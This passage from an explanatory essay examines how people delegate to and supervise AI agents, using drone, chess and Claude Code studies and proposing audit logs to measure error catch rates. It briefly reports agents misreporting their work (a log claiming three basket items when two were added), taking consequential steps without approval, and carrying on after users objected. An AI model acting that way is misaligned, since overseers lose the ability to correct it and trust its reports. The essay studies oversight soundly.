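where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Anna's d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.7, and Ben's is 0. Carla, who takes over in 95% of failing cases and 50% of sound ones, has a d′ of about 1.6. She is nearly as good as Anna at telling the cases apart, but far more cautious.

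Whether Carla is too cautious depends on how much is lost when the agent fails. If the agent would fail in 5% of situations and each failure loses 100, Carla's average loss is 2.9 and Anna's is 2.15. If each failure loses 10,000, Carla's average loss is 79 and Anna's is 124. So a researcher who has both rates also needs to know the loss from each kind of error to say whose reliance is better.

If an agent fails on only some runs from a given state, a researcher can count the case as failing when the chance of failure is above the user's threshold.

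### What people consider before they delegate

Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, studied how stated trust relates to the decision to hand over control. They recruited 400 people online to work with a simulated drone, which followed a script and did not use reinforcement learning.

In the first task, the drone searched for targets at one of two locations, which differed in weather and number of targets. Participants said where they would go, predicted where the drone would go and whether it would succeed, and then either let it decide or took over. They lost three points if they took over. After each of five rounds, they saw the outcome and rated the drone's capability, its risk tolerance and their overall trust in it. They then made similar decisions about mapping and firefighting, without seeing the outcomes.

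Each participant encountered one of four drones, which were either capable or weak and either bold or cautious. The capable drones succeeded every time in clear weather and 66% of the time in thunderstorms. The weak ones succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms.

People trusted the drone more when they thought it was more capable and, to a lesser extent, when they thought it was bolder. Trust was 4.2 points higher for each ten-point increase in rated capability and 1.8 points higher for each ten-point increase in rated boldness.

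People's decisions to delegate depended on whether they thought the drone's boldness matched their own risk preference. Each ten-point increase in their rating of the drone's boldness was associated with about 24% higher odds of delegating among people who preferred the riskier option, and about 16% lower odds among those who preferred the safer one. These percentages are calculated from the coefficients of the study's statistical model, which combines all three tasks. Two people who agreed on how bold the drone was could therefore make opposite decisions, both for good reasons.

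Xie and colleagues found that overall trust alone predicted delegation less well than a fuller model that included intention and capability. They compared the models by AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra variables. The trust-only model scored 82 points worse than the full model. Removing intention from the full model made its score 84 points worse, and removing capability made it 39 points worse.

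In another comparison, the researchers told half the participants that another person was choosing the drone's location, although the same software chose it in both groups. People who believed this reported higher trust but did not delegate significantly more often (p = 0.32).

After the tasks, participants tried to identify which of the four types they had worked with. Those who knew it was a robot were right 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The weak, cautious drone was the hardest to recognise. Among participants who worked with it, about 23% of those who knew it was a robot mistook it for the capable, cautious one, as did 53% of those who thought another person was choosing. Xie and colleagues suggest that it looked capable because it chose safer locations and so succeeded more often. An agent that avoids hard cases could mislead its users in the same way. They would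 see a good record, then leave it in control of a hard case that it couldn't avoid.

The study explains what people decided, but it doesn't establish whether they were right. The researchers never specified how well the drone could perform in the mapping and firefighting tasks, so there was no correct decision to compare people's choices with.

### Switching control during a task

Xie and colleagues asked for one decision per scenario, but a user who works with an agent continuously can change her mind at any moment. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) records such changes in games of chess.

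The study used a chess variant in which two partners share each move. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides where to move it. At every turn, the human player chose one role and the computer partner, Maia, took the other. Maia imitates human moves at the level of an average club player, so it was not a reinforcement-learning agent either. It also never had full control of a move.

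Eight members of a chess club, from novices to strong players, each practised on four positions and then played a full game. The researchers excluded first moves and positions that were already won or lost, which left 381 choices of role, of which 133 were switches from the previous turn.

Before a switch, players' gaze covered a greater height of the board (p = 0.01) and moved less predictably (p = 0.001). Players also switched more often in fragile positions, where the game could easily turn (p = 0.04). Their faces showed slightly stronger signs of surprise before a switch, but this could have been chance (p = 0.055). These tests pool many turns from the same few people, which tends to make p-values too small.

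In interviews, players said they took the role of hand when they had too many options, so that the computer would narrow them down. They took the role of brain to make sure a particular piece moved, for example to save it from capture. Trust in the partner was only one of their reasons, so switching roles does not always mean that trust has changed.

Nargund and colleagues then trained a program to predict switches, second by second, while the player was thinking:

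| Information the program used | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze, facial expression and the state of the game | 64.7% | 0.63 |
| Gaze and facial expression only | 60.5% | 0.65 |

These accuracies are poor. The modelling data contained 128 switches in 361 turns, so a program that always predicted "no switch" would be right in 64.5% of turns. The comparison is rough, because long turns supplied more of the one-second samples than short ones. The F1 scores are more encouraging, since a program that always predicted a switch would score about 0.52. However, the data came from seven players, so the scores may not hold for other people.

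Players made slightly worse moves after switching, worsening the position by an average of 43 hundredths of a pawn, compared with 33 otherwise (p = 0.008). But they switched in harder positions, where anyone plays worse, so the difference doesn't show that they should have switched less. To check, researchers could have the computer play the same turn without the switch, then compare the two moves using a strong chess engine.

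The players' trust ratings seemed to follow the result of the game. The five who won rated their trust at 3.5 out of 6 on average, and the three who drew rated it at 1.8, although every game had the same partner at the same strength.

First impressions may also affect how much people trust an agent. Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, tested two agents that used a reinforcement-learning method to predict a recurring hazard and warned the participant by vibration. One agent learned quickly, while the other learned slowly but became more accurate. The participant usually waited for the quick learner's warning and often moved before the slow learner's. However, the only participant belonged to the research team and knew both agents well. The quick learner also warned earlier than necessary,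 which made waiting for it safer. Brenneis and colleagues say they cannot make any conclusive statement, so the study suggests a hypothesis to test and is not evidence about users in general.

### What users of Claude Code do

The largest body of data on how people supervise an agent comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. It runs on a language model, and such models are now usually trained partly by reinforcement learning.

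By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each command or change to a file. She can also turn on automatic approval, let it work and interrupt when she wants to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how both habits change with experience, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
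| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | about 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the rise in interruptions is a sign that experienced users are still watching, and may have a better sense of when to intervene.

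The other reading is that people have stopped reviewing what the agents do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accept 93% of approval requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If new users were barely reading the requests, those who turned on automatic approval may have given up a check that was already ineffective without adopting another.

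Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings also push new users towards approval, so some of the change may come from people adjusting a setting they never liked. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differed from the rest from the start.

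### Why the rates fit both readings

Users interrupt agents to correct errors, but also for other reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help and wanted to continue alone. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found a similar mixture among people who supervised agents on websites. They stepped in to correct mistakes, break loops and prevent mistakes they could not undo, and also when the agent ignored a preference or a page failed to load.

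Even if every interruption were an attempt to stop an error, the rate would not show how many errors users missed. Here are invented figures for 1,000 turns by each of three users:

| | Turns that would go wrong | Caught | Needless interruptions | Interruption rate | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New user | 60 | 40 | 10 | 5% | 67% |
| Experienced user who watches closely | 100 | 80 | 10 | 9% | 80% |
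| Experienced user whose attention has lapsed | 200 | 80 | 10 | 9% | 40% |

Each experienced user interrupts the agent 90 times, and 80 of those interruptions are useful. The attentive user misses 20 errors, while the inattentive user misses 120 because they have given the agent harder work. Anthropic's figures would be the same for both. To decide which interpretation is right, someone has to find out which uninterrupted turns went wrong.

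The 93% acceptance rate is weak evidence that users have stopped reviewing requests, for the same reason. Users would accept 93% of requests whether they correctly refused the 7% that deserved refusal or refused 7% at random.

Anthropic publishes both kinds of error rate for a program that approves actions in the user's place. The program let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Those cases also include only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic says the program is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. We can't tell how many users are that careful without the same two error rates for them.

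A later analysis, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looks at users' knowledge instead, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those with novices.

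Expert users may well be better at spotting and correcting errors, which would support Anthropic's interpretation. But Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so the rating partly measures the skill it is meant to explain. A session also counted as a verified success if there was hard evidence such as passing tests, saved work or the user's confirmation, so it could still count if it contained a mistake that both the tests and the user missed.

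### Whether users notice errors

Experiments can fill this gap, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect but still passed the checks.

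Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many ran checks that were too general to expose the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

Neither reading of the Claude Code data has to be right for every kind of error. A user who lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong will do well if she can see the error. If the code runs and the tests pass but the result is still incorrect, she has no cue to step in. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one user reported not going through much of the agent's work unless it wasn't working. Another began checking properly again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

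Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found similar lapses with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and works with files. Its display lists the agent's plan and every action, and the user can take over the browser at any time. Twelve employees of a large technology company, all new to this agent, ran three set tasks at once. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, these were the results:

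| Task | Attempts that ended wrongly |
| --- | --- |
| Put a particular pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List all of a website's tuna appetisers | 5 of 10 |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes for a family | 10 of 12 |

In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two. In most of the failed appetiser attempts, the agent had not scrolled down to a section whose heading was already visible.

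After trying several other displays, the researchers used what they had learned to design one that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people tested it. They found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These effect sizes are uncertain because so few people took part, but a company that judged the display by users' confidence would have mistaken this overconfidence for an improvement.

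People who wrongly accepted an answer often justified it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. The displays that emphasised the overall process made this worse. Policy summaries and other explanations have the same problem, since a sensible-looking method can hide one bad step.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 reported incidents by what went wrong between people and AI systems. In 60, nobody intervened in time, often because the agent took a consequential step without pausing for approval. In 42, someone recognised the problem but tried unsuccessfully to stop the agent or transfer control. In 25 of those, the user objected and the agent carried on or made things worse.

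Those 25 users relied on the agent appropriately, at least at that moment, but they would look negligent in a log that recorded only successful takeovers. A fair measure has to count failed attempts too. Collections of incidents can't be used to calculate the catch rate or the needless takeover rate, because they leave out errors that users stopped in time and times when the agent did well.

### Logs that would settle the question

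Researchers need field logs that record what the agent did or would have done each time the user took over and each time the user did nothing. The two cases need different methods.

After a user takes over, researchers can replay the agent from the same point without the user to see what it would have done, as they could in a driving simulator. This is fairly easy with a coding agent, because software can copy the files and conversation at the interruption and let the agent continue in an isolated environment. When new users refuse to approve an action, that should count as a takeover too. They stop many errors at the approval stage, so leaving out refusals would make them seem to catch too few.

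When the user does nothing, the agent carries on, so its real actions are available, but it is hard to tell whether they were right. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* cites a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department for A$440,000. The report contained invented references, which an academic outside the firm found only after publication. A log from the day of writing would not have shown this failure, so experts would have to audit a random sample of the work that users let through.

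The samples can be quite small. Suppose that a log covers 100,000 turns, of which users interrupted 9,000:

| | Interrupted turns | Turns left alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number in the log | 9,000 | 91,000 |
| Number that researchers check | 500, by replay | 1,000, by audit |
| Went wrong, or would have | 300 (60%) | 40 (4%) |
| Estimate for the whole log | 5,400 errors caught | 3,640 errors missed |

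Users therefore caught 5,400 of about 9,040 errors, a catch rate of 60%. They also interrupted 3,600 of about 90,960 correct turns, a needless takeover rate of 4%. Because the audit covered 1,000 turns, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 67%, but even at 67% users would have missed a third of the errors, which is a serious lapse.

Researchers would then calculate both rates separately for new and experienced users, on tasks of similar difficulty. Experienced users' catch rate should be at least as high as new users' if they have moved from approving to monitoring, and lower if their review has lapsed. The audit should also report silent errors separately, because users could be good at catching visible failures but bad at catching silent ones.

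Privacy makes this harder. Anthropic says it cannot inspect the underlying conversations by hand, so an audit would need volunteers or the company's own staff, who may be more careful than most users. With participants' consent, researchers could also plant errors in their work, so that the researchers would know the right answers in advance.

Vehicles need the same kind of log, but nobody can rerun a real drive, so researchers would have to rebuild each scene in a simulator, including those in which the driver did nothing, as in the BlueCruise crashes. Flight tests may be more practical because they already record so much. In the Air Combat Evolution programme, run by the American military research agency DARPA, learned agents have flown a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard who could take control. Researchers could replay the moments when those pilots took control, along with a sample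 of moments when they didn't, and compare the pilots' stated trust with how well they had judged the agent.
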